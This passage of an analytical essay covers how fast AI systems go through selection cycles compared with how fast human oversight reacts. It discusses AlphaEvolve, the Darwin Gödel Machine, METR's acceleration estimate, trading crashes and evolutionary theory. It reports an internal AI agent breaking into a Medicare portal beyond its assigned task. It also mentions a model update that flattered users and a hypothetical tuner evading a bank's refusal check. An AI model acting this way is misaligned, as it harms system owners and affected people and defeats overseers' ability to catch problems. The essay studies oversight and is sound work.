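The software can also make a fast proxy necessary. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the manual for the commercial version, limits a run to seven days. A run that short can't select on three-month retention, so a customer with a slow goal needs a proxy that can be measured within the week. The manual also recommends continuous scores over pass or fail, because the search depends on detecting small improvements.

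### How cycle times compare

The figures for people, firms and budgets in this table are round numbers. The two AI rows follow from published run times and limits.

| System | What counts as one cycle | Rough length | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | One generation | 25 to 30 years | Growing up |
| Listed firms | Half of a group of firms disappears | About 10 years | Losses, mergers and takeovers |
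| Governments | One budget round | 1 year | The political calendar |
| Software releases | One change of AlphaEvolve's default language model | 91 days, then 27 days | Development of the next model |
| Laboratory bacteria | One generation in a long-running experiment | 3 to 4 hours on average | Waiting for fresh food |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | One new coding agent | About 8 hours | Probably testing |
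| AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud | One new program, at default settings | Under 15 minutes | Depends on the customer's test |

Bacteria show how one slow stage can limit the pace of selection. *E. coli* can divide about every 20 minutes in a rich broth. In the experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988, researchers move one percent of each population to fresh food once a day. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes six or seven doublings, then run out of food and stop growing until the next transfer. A mutant that divides faster gets a larger share of the food and tends to take over, but the population still goes through only six or seven generations a day.

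Speed of adaptation depends on what changes in each cycle as well as on how long the cycle lasts. The bacteria go through more than 2,000 generations a year, but most new cells carry no new mutation. An automated search that uses a language model makes a deliberate change in every cycle, so 80 of its cycles can achieve more than thousands of bacterial generations. Cycle length alone is therefore not enough to rank the systems in the table by speed of adaptation.

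### AlphaEvolve

A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a working program, marks the parts AlphaEvolve may change, and adds an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database, along with some other past programs for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model replies with a set of edits. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent, runs the evaluator on the resulting child, and stores the child in the database with its scores. Many of these steps run at the same time. The 2025 version used two models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a more capable one to occasionally contribute a better idea.

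Much of AlphaEvolve's design deals with the time and computing needed for evaluation. Candidates can take easy tests first, and only those that do well move on to harder ones. Novikov and colleagues compare AlphaEvolve with FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that needed millions of suggestions from a language model and could only handle tests that took up to 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of suggestions, so its users can spend about 100 hours of computing on testing each one. Better suggestions produce more change per cycle, which makes slower tests practical. A 100-hour test would take about four days on one machine but only about an hour on 100, so they recommend splitting the test across many machines.

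AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, where the best method of its kind had needed 49 since 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75 percent of the time and beat it about 20 percent of the time. It also sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23 percent on average, which cut total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve did in days the kind of tuning that had taken engineers several months. Because Gemini models wrote AlphaEvolve's suggestions, this was a small case of a system shortening its own development cycle.

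When the researchers switched off evolution, so that the language model always started from the same initial program, the results were clearly worse for the same amount of computing. This suggests that the number of successive rounds matters as well as the number of variants.

Other stages remained slow. Human experts had to confirm that one piece of AlphaEvolve's optimised code was correct for all possible inputs. AlphaEvolve's simplification of a chip circuit had to wait for the next chip, and designing a chip can take years. People also have to work out what to ask for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. This work is in addition to *P*, *E* and *D*, but users do most of it once per problem instead of once per cycle. After that, the loop can run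 as fast as its slowest automated stage.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Boudry discussed as a case of domestication, applies selection to the agents that write the code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with fixed weights and some code around it. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring high scorers and agents with few children. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. Any resulting child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive.

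The idea is that changing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Improvement soon tapered off in runs where the agent making the changes stayed fixed. It also suffered in runs that dropped the archive and always built on the latest agent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent did worse than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have missed it.

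One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced 80 new agents, or one about every four hours. Since the system worked on two at a time, each took about eight hours. To save time, the researchers tested the agents in stages. Each new agent attempted ten tasks, those that passed attempted 50 more, and only the strongest went on to a total of 200. The early scores are noisy because they come from so few tasks, so a good agent can look mediocre at first.

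The language models in this experiment are now old, but the improvements to the surrounding code carried over to a model that was newer at the time. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, the original agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. A developer who replaces the model can therefore keep much of the improvement from earlier cycles.

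### What came next

AlphaEvolve is now a commercial product. Google's servers generate the program variants, and the customer's own machines test them and send back the scores. By default, a run on Google Cloud produces 100 programs one at a time and stops after 24 hours, so it can finish all 100 only if they average less than 15 minutes each. The upper limits are 100,000 programs, 30 in progress at once, and seven days. Reaching all three would require producing and testing each program in about three minutes. Evaluation time therefore still determines what AlphaEvolve is good for. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes using it to improve code that computes on encrypted data without decrypting it, a task where software can time and check every candidate. Similar systems are available outside Google, including the open-source one described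 in *CodeEvolve* (2025), which equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

The successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine change the selection process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descent is, because a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while it works on a software problem, without waiting for a separate round of development. In Hyperagents, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the system can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Each of these changes aims to get more improvement from a given amount of testing.

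### Research inside one AI company

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine work on narrow problems with clear scores. Developing a new AI model is a much larger cycle, in which researchers propose ideas, test them in experiments and put the best ones into the next model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI has made this cycle faster. METR evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic makes the Claude models.

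Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

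The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

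The estimate covers one company and tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that it may not apply to messier work. It also measures the overall rate of change, so the index does not show whether a doubled rate comes from twice as many cycles, twice as much improvement in each, or a mixture of the two.

METR tentatively judges that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Part of the wider trend may come from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up, apparently because of these models. They brought a one-off jump in scores as well as a faster trend.

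If AI does explain most of the doubling, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress on methods is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same computing power, researchers would then have to get four to nine times as much done. Each new improvement is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, settles on a very uncertain estimate of about ten times.

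In terms of the three stages, labour mostly produces variants and experiments evaluate them. In Cotra's model, extra labour can partly make up for scarce experiments, for example because researchers who think longer can run fewer bad ones. Without such substitution, the limit is much tighter. In a discussion of a post by Kwa, another METR researcher, one commenter considers a case where coding takes half of the researchers' time and the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. Even infinitely fast coding would then at most double output.

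Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives AI less of the credit. Tadepalli argues that once AI had made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experimental computing to the power 0.45, so doubling the computing alone makes progress about 37 percent faster. Counting the growth in experimental computing brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute does not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument concerns computing for experiments. The size of computing power's contribution affects how much a government could slow the cycle by restricting it.

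Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also redacted. Research at Anthropic has probably sped up considerably, but the public does not know which stage now limits it.

### Adoption across the economy

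A company can improve its models quickly without the rest of the economy changing as fast. This is the central argument of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish invention from innovation, which turns an invention into useful products, and from diffusion, the spread of those products. Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool.

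Diffusion is slow because people have to learn new habits and organisations have to find new ways of working. According to an interview on the website of the publisher O'Reilly, the speed of adoption depends on how fast human behaviour can change. Electricity is a well-known precedent. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had rearranged their buildings and production lines, which took decades. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades" too.

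This is compatible with METR's finding, because METR measured invention at one company. In the terms used here, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that *D* is very long for the economy, so a shorter *P* or *E* in a laboratory changes little outside it. They are probably right about first adoption. A bank has to choose a supplier, satisfy its regulators and retrain its staff before an AI system answers its first customer, and most of these steps remain even with a better model.

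The argument is weaker once the system is in place, because the bank can then replace a prompt in minutes, and its staff may not notice. Upgrades can also arrive without the user deciding to make them. Google changed AlphaEvolve's default model on September 29, 2026 and again 27 days later, so a customer who had not specified a model got a new one the next time they set up an experiment. Existing experiments keep their old model, and customers can choose a fixed one. Slow diffusion therefore limits how many organisations have an AI tool ecosystem more than it limits how fast each ecosystem changes.

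Slow diffusion also delays the market's correction of a bad bank. That correction depends on human habits too, because customers have to hear about the bank's refusals, compare it with other banks and move their accounts. If that takes two years and the bank's tuner completes one cycle a day, the prompts go through more than 700 cycles before customers have finished responding to the first.

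## Can human oversight react before selection has done its work?

The bank does not have to wait for its customers to leave. Its own staff may notice the refusals first. Whether they act soon enough depends on how their whole delay compares with a selection cycle. Oversight latency is the time from the start of a problem until people have detected it, decided what to do and acted:

oversight latency = detection time + decision time + action time

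Dividing it by the length of a cycle gives the number of cycles that pass uncorrected:

uncorrected cycles = oversight latency / cycle time

A week's delay is about a fiftieth of a cycle for a government with an annual budget, but 84 cycles for the bank if its cycles last two hours.

### A small advantage over one week

Suppose the bank runs many versions of its disputed-payments prompt side by side. Every two hours, software gives more of the disputes to the versions that have been closing them fastest. The version with the evening-deadline line starts with 1 percent of the disputes, and its odds (its own share divided by the share of all the other versions) grow by 5 percent per cycle. After *n* cycles,

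odds = (0.01 / 0.99) × 1.05ⁿ

share = odds / (1 + odds)

After one day, or 12 cycles, the odds have grown by a factor of about 1.8 and the version's share of disputes is about 1.8 percent. After seven days, or 84 cycles, the odds have grown by a factor of about 60 and the share is about 38 percent. The share passes 50 percent on the eighth day and 99 percent on the sixteenth. The first day of delay therefore adds less than one percentage point to the share, while the eighth adds about 14.

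The calculation assumes that the advantage stays the same, that copies of the version keep the line, that no better version appears, and that chance effects average out. The last assumption fails in small populations. In a bank of only 100 prompts, 1 percent is a single prompt. A standard result in population genetics is that a single new variant with a 5 percent advantage dies out by chance roughly nine times in ten, if the number of copies each variant leaves is largely random.

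The result is also sensitive to the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Share after one day | Share after seven days |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.8% | 38% |
| Advantage of 10 percent per cycle | 3.1% | 97% |
| Advantage halves every day | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| Version starts at 0.01 percent | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| One cycle a day | 1.05% | 1.4% |

The advantage might fade because customers learn to have their transaction numbers ready, and the deadline then closes few cases. The version's share levels off at just over 3 percent. It does not disappear, because nothing selects against it, but the bank has plenty of time to find it. The advantage might also grow, for example if the bank's router learns to send this version the cases it closes fastest.

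A new version is harder to detect while it is rare, because it has little noticeable effect. Suppose the bank handles 1,000 disputes a day and normally refuses 100 of them, and the new version refuses twice as often as the others. After one day, it adds about two refusals to a daily total that already varies by nine or ten (one standard deviation). It takes nearly five and a half days for the increase to reach two standard deviations, and by then the version handles 19 percent of disputes. If staff need another day and a half to find the cause and remove it, the version will be handling more than a third of disputes by the time they finish.

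### Automated trading

Financial markets offer the best-documented cases of software that acts faster than its supervisors. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates share trading. Their staff took 12 days to issue *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) and almost five months to issue their final report, which forms part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

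The regulators traced the crash to an investor who wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor's algorithm sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb. Fast trading programs were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster.

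According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28, software at the exchange, CME, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to rise, although the algorithm kept selling until 2:51. CME Group (2010) argues that the pause worked because it let traders enter, change or cancel orders, which brought buyers back. Nobody had to understand the crash during those five seconds, because the exchange had decided beforehand what would trigger a pause. Detecting the problem and deciding to pause therefore took almost no time.

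Knight Capital, a large US broker, had no such arrangement on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth, where the flag switched Power Peg back on.

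Power Peg originally stopped once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares without retesting the old code, so the eighth server kept sending orders without limit. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight ended up losing over $460 million.

Most of this delay came after people had seen that something was wrong. Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but staff did not usually read such emails. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected trades from several sources and the monitoring tool lagged. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. While trying to fix the problem, its staff removed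 the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on Power Peg there as well.

Some price movements end before anyone could notice them. In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) searched US share prices from 2006 to early 2011 and found 18,520 very short crashes and spikes. They defined a crash as a price ticking down at least ten times in a row and falling by more than 0.8 percent within 1.5 seconds, and a spike as the reverse. For comparison, they say a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that her king is in check. They suggest that crowds of competing algorithms caused the events, though price data alone can support this only indirectly.

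These cases are examples of fast interaction rather than fast selection. Knight's router ran the same old code millions of times without improving, and the E-mini seller's algorithm followed one rule throughout. Selection does occur when trading firms drop algorithms that lose money and build on those that make it, but it did not occur during the Flash Crash or Knight's 45 minutes.

How quickly staff must respond depends on how the harm builds up. In trading, it grows with every order, so Knight's 45 minutes was disastrous. In the bank's example, it grows with every cycle, and 45 minutes is less than half a cycle, so staff who reacted as quickly as Knight's would stop the new version before it had gained anything. They would probably take much longer, though, because a few extra refusals are much harder to notice than the billions of dollars of unwanted shares that Knight's staff could see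 as they watched the market open.

### The Medicare portal

People took far longer to respond to a break-in by an AI agent in June 2026. The agent was an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Assigned to research medical spending, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the portal held aggregate data on health spending and that the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

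Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare. The last column converts each delay into the bank's two-hour cycles.

| Stage | Dates in Australia | Length | Two-hour cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | June 19 to August 12 | 54 days | 648 |
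| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | August 12 to September 10 | 29 days | 348 |
| From the email to its first reader | September 10 to 11 | Almost 36 hours | About 18 |
| From the first reading to confirmation of the vulnerability | September 11 to 15 | About 4 days | About 48 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to inform the government. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later. OpenAI said it wanted to complete its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. At the rates in the bank's example, the 29 days before the email would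 be enough for a version to go from handling 1 percent of disputes to nearly all of them.

But detection took even longer than notification. If OpenAI had told Services Australia on the day it recorded the break-in, the total would have fallen from about 88 days to about 59, which is still some 700 of the bank's cycles. The Australian authorities had not noticed the break-in. OpenAI found it only by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs after a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

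Such searches are slow because there is so much to read. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) puts the material in OpenAI's wider review at about 50 petabytes, and OpenAI expected the work to take months. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. People notice some faults much sooner. In 2025, OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but users could see that fault in their own conversations.

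The break-in was a single episode, so it is not evidence of fast selection either. However, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it happened during internal training and evaluation, and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. If a training run had rewarded the agent for data it obtained this way, later versions could have picked up the habit weeks before anyone read the logs.

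### Four ways to gain time

Like the exchange, the bank could pause its system when something looks wrong. This need not affect customers, because the bank can freeze each version's share of messages while all the versions keep answering. The bank would then lose a few cycles of improvement.

The difficulty is knowing when to pause. CME's software responds to sudden price movements, but the version with the evening deadline never gains more than about 1.2 percentage points of share in one cycle. A trigger set at two points would not go off at any time as that share rose from 1 to 99 percent. A freeze also leaves the bad version with the share it has already reached, so somebody still has to find and remove it.

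Even in markets, a short pause leaves some problems unsolved. FIA, a futures industry association, reported that after the five-second pause in May 2010, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before. The pause covered only futures, and a second shortage of buyers, for individual shares, began at about the same time. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of the regulators' advisory committee thought five seconds had worked well but might be too short if a major news event moved the market.

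Staged releases don't need a trigger. The bank could hold every new version to 5 percent of disputes until someone has reviewed it. The version with the deadline would reach that limit in just under three days and stay there, so after a week it would have 5 percent of disputes instead of 38. However, good versions would have to wait too. If the tuner produces one new version per cycle and each review takes an hour, the bank needs 12 hours of reviewing every day, and faster cycles would require more.

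Limiting each version's share of disputes also does not limit the combined reach of a line the versions share. If ten versions inherit the evening-deadline line and each handles 5 percent of disputes, the line affects half of all disputes. Each stage of a release can reveal only the faults that occur during that stage. Knight released its new code in stages, starting on July 27, but the customer orders that activated the old function did not arrive until August 1, so the earlier stages gave no warning. A short trial also misses slow harms, such as the loss of customers.

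A third option is to limit how often the system may update itself. The bank can work out a suitable limit from its own latency:

minimum cycle time = oversight latency / number of cycles it can tolerate

The version needs about 34 cycles to grow from 1 to 5 percent. If the bank wants to catch the version by then and needs seven days to respond, the cycles must last at least five hours. If the bank needs 83 days, the time between the Medicare break-in and OpenAI's email, they must last about two and a half days. The formula treats the version's advantage as known, and a larger advantage would require longer cycles.

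Such a limit would slow improvement. Urgent repairs would also have to wait unless the bank exempts them, and then it has to decide what counts as urgent. The limit is also easy to get around. A bank that may update its live system only once a day can still run 12 cycles of selection on recorded conversations overnight and release the winner in the morning. To be of much use, the limit has to cover the search for better versions as well as their release.

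Automated checks make oversight react faster. The SEC listed several that Knight lacked, including a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and a limit on the firm's total exposure that would automatically stop further orders. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. Either the order comparison or the automatic exposure limit could have cut the delay from 45 minutes to perhaps seconds.

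The bank could run a simple check that compares refusals by version instead of watching only the total. After three days, the version with the deadline has handled about 80 disputes and refused about 16, while the other versions would have refused about eight of the same number. That difference is about three standard deviations. If staff again take a day and a half to act, they remove the version when it is handling about 12 percent of disputes, compared with over a third when they watched only the total.

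The main drawback of automated checks is false alarms. If the bank checks one measure daily, an alarm set at two standard deviations above normal goes off by chance about eight times a year. With 100 measures it goes off about twice a day, and staff may stop acting on the alarms, just as Knight's staff failed to act on their 97 emails. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect real problems.

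Checks also miss failures their designers did not anticipate, and designers tend to focus on the last failure. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It responded with fixes for that particular system, and the SEC criticised it for not considering more broadly how to stop erroneous orders.

In a system that selects, a check also becomes part of the selection criterion, because versions that set it off disappear and versions that avoid it survive. If the bank blocks every prompt that refuses a claim over a missing transaction number, the tuner may switch to a longer form instead. Customers then give up on their own, and the number of refusals looks normal. The bank should therefore keep some measures out of the tuner's reach, such as interviews with a random sample of customers whose disputes it has closed.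 Interviews are slow and expensive, but the tuner can adapt to their results only through the decisions that staff base on them.

### Can a company afford to slow down?

Operators choose how short an AI system's cycles are, so they can make the system wait if people cannot keep up. Using a language model does not require the bank to reallocate disputes every two hours, and Google already limits the length of an AlphaEvolve run. AI differs in this from bacteria, whose generation time nobody can change at will.

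The usual answer is that those who wait lose out to competitors. Hendrycks expects companies to cut back on checking for this reason. The bank completes about 34 cycles a week if each takes five hours, compared with 84 if each takes two. A rival that keeps the shorter cycle may close disputes sooner and advertise that it does.

The cases above offer suggestive but thin evidence of this pressure. Knight wrote its new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on August 1, less than a month after the SEC had approved it. The SEC did not blame the deadline, but a broker that arrived late would presumably have lost business. Fortune reported that in September 2026 the heads of major AI firms asked the United Nations to find a way to regulate the technology they were building. Their request is consistent with a belief that they can't safely slow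 down alone, although firms have other reasons for wanting rules. However, Prokerala mentions reports that OpenAI cancelled the planned release of a model that September after tests, so firms do not always give in to competition.

How much a company loses by slowing down depends on what the extra cycles achieve. Fewer cycles make the product worse if the score still tracks what customers want. Otherwise, the company loses little of value by skipping them, though it may still lose sales if buyers compare suppliers by closing speed alone. Competition is therefore most dangerous in markets where buyers can see the score but not the harm.

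A rule that binds everybody removes much of the penalty for waiting. CME's pause stops all E-mini traders at once, so none of them falls behind. Since 2011, the SEC has likewise required every broker with direct access to the market to have controls against erroneous orders. But Knight was subject to this rule when it lost $460 million. Its compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router itself failed. A year after the rule took effect, they were still adding important systems to the list. A similar rule for AI tool ecosystems would need inspectors who test whether a company can stop its system and how long this takes.

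Companies can also do much to catch harms sooner before they have to slow anything down. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented Knight's losses, and Services Australia could have read its inbox more often. These measures shorten the latency without lengthening the cycle, so they create almost no competitive disadvantage. Harms that take months to appear force a harder choice, because no alarm can detect them sooner. The bank then has to either lengthen its cycles or accept that hundreds of them will pass before it learns what they did.

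## Does exact copying make many components act as one?

In the bank's example, the version with the evening deadline could grow from 1 percent of disputes to more than a third in a week because every copy kept the line about the deadline. If each round of copying had garbled the prompt a little, that line might have vanished before selection could spread it. Early life had this problem and firms still do, but the bank doesn't, because software copies prompts and model weights without error.

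Exact copying may also affect how the parts of a system cooperate. Biologists explain much of the cooperation in a beehive or a body by how closely related the bees or cells are, and two copies of the same model seem as closely related as possible.

### How accurate copying has to be

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated how long a self-copying molecule can be before copying errors destroy the information it carries. Imagine a population of molecules, each a string of *L* symbols. One sequence, the master, replicates *s* times as fast as all the others, which are equally poor. Copying gets each symbol wrong with probability *u*. A copy of the master is then perfect with probability (1 − *u*)^*L*, which is close to e^(−*uL*) when *u* is small. The master survives only if its advantage makes up for the copies it loses to errors, so *s* × e^(−*uL*) must be greater than 1. Rearranging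 this gives the error threshold:

*L* < ln(*s*) / *u*

If the master replicates twice as fast as its rivals and copying gets one symbol in a thousand wrong, the molecule can be at most about 693 symbols long. At that length, half of the copies contain an error, which cancels the twofold advantage. Accuracy affects this limit much more than the advantage does. A fourfold advantage would only double the limit, whereas copying ten times as accurately would raise it tenfold.

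The threshold creates a puzzle about the origin of life. Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry (2014), in *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, note that an error rate of 1 percent, already optimistic for early molecules, limits them to about 100 symbols. That seems too short to encode the enzymes that would make copying more accurate. If half of all mutations leave a molecule working as before, the molecule can be roughly twice as long. Szilágyi and colleagues allowed for harmless mutations in 305 short RNA molecules with useful functions, and found that copying with 99 percent accuracy could maintain any one of them.

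The simple formula also assumes that every mutant can still reproduce. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, holds that the error threshold disappears when some mutations are lethal, while *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* argues that it remains. Whichever is right, selection can preserve only what is passed on through copying.

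Digital copying is far from such a limit. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters is a string of 16 trillion bits. With a twofold advantage, Eigen's formula would require fewer than about four errors per 100 trillion bits copied. Ordinary software achieves this by computing a checksum, a short number that depends on the whole file, before and after copying. If the two numbers differ, it copies the file again.

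The bank's prompts do pick up errors when a language model rewrites them. Suppose a prompt has 40 instructions and each rewrite has a 2 percent chance of dropping or garbling any given instruction. Only 45 percent of rewrites would then keep all 40, and by Eigen's formula, selection with a twofold advantage could preserve at most about 35 instructions. The tuner avoids this loss because it stores the old version unchanged and can start from it again. The bank can therefore mutate its prompts when it wants new versions and copy them perfectly the rest of the time, which no organism can do.

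### Could firms evolve if AI ran them?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that firms copy themselves too inaccurately for selection to build anything complex. He accepts that firms compete, sometimes found new firms and sometimes die. But a new firm resembles its parent only loosely, because much of a firm's character comes from its leaders, who cannot be copied. If the resemblance is gone after four generations, selection can never accumulate more than four generations' worth of improvement. In his biological example, a gene with a 3 percent advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and a second gene that depends on it can arise only after that.

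He compares bankrupt firms to stars that burn out early. We see fewer such stars, but new stars do not inherit whatever made the survivors last. He thinks the complex features of firms come mostly from the people who design them, and that bankruptcy adds only a little by removing some firms. He gives selection a smaller role than Nelson and Winter's theory of routines does, though both accounts give a large role to deliberate search.

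Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) argues that AI would let firms copy their workers. The owners of a firm staffed entirely by AI could make a million copies of the best engineer, including the judgement that a person needs years to acquire. They could also copy a whole team that had worked well together and put the copies to work on a thousand projects. Patel, a podcaster, borrows his account of human firms from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argues that the descendants of one superb corporation have not taken over every market because corporations consist of people, who are not easy to copy. Patel is only 25 percent sure that his essay roughly describes how fully automated firms will work.

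Such copying would give firms accurate inheritance, but Yudkowsky also requires frequent births and a link between a trait and success that lasts through many rounds. A firm that founded a copy of itself every month would take 64 years to go through 768 generations, while the bank's prompts, at two hours per cycle, would take 64 days. The link between traits and success would also be less reliable for firms, because a hundred copies of a successful firm would have to compete for the original's customers, and its licences and reputation would not copy with it. If AI does make firms evolve, it will probably do so through selection among the components inside them, while whole firms multiply much more slowly.

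Simple changes take far less time than complex ones. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of a self-copying machine in which one mutation disables the off switch. Its descendants could then multiply disastrously without evolving anything new. The evening-deadline line is also a simple change.

Exact copying can also stop selection, because selection needs differences. Yudkowsky makes this point about nanodevices, hypothetical molecular machines that build copies of themselves. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, suggested encrypting their instructions, and Yudkowsky adds that the encryption should make a single wrong bit scramble the whole text. All working devices would then be nearly identical, so the covariance in the Price equation would be close to zero. If the bank ran 1,000 identical agents and switched off its tuner, it would also have nothing to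 select among. The bank can largely decide how much variation its system contains, while nobody has that much control over variation among bacteria or firms.

### Why identical parts might work for the group

Patel claims that copies of a single AI manager would run a firm without the usual principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue their own aims at the firm's expense. However, he expects a worse principal-agent problem between the AI managers, who would know everything about the firm, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing. Evolutionary biology has a precise version of the idea that copies do not work against one another.

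In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours a trait that makes its bearer help others at its own expense. The trait spreads if

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much likelier the recipient is to carry the same trait than a random member of the population. It is 1 for clones, 0.5 for full siblings in most animals and 0 for strangers. If the benefit is 1.5 and the cost is 1, selection favours helping a clone, because 1.5 is more than 1. It does not favour helping a sibling, because 0.75 is less than 1.

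Suppose the bank's agents work in pairs, and half of them write notes that make their partner's next case easier. The bank uses each agent's own score to decide how many copies of it to run in the next round. An agent gets three copies by default, loses one if it spends time writing notes, and gains 1.5 if its partner writes notes for it.

A two-level form of the Price equation shows what happens. For groups of equal size, and traits that pass on unchanged, it is

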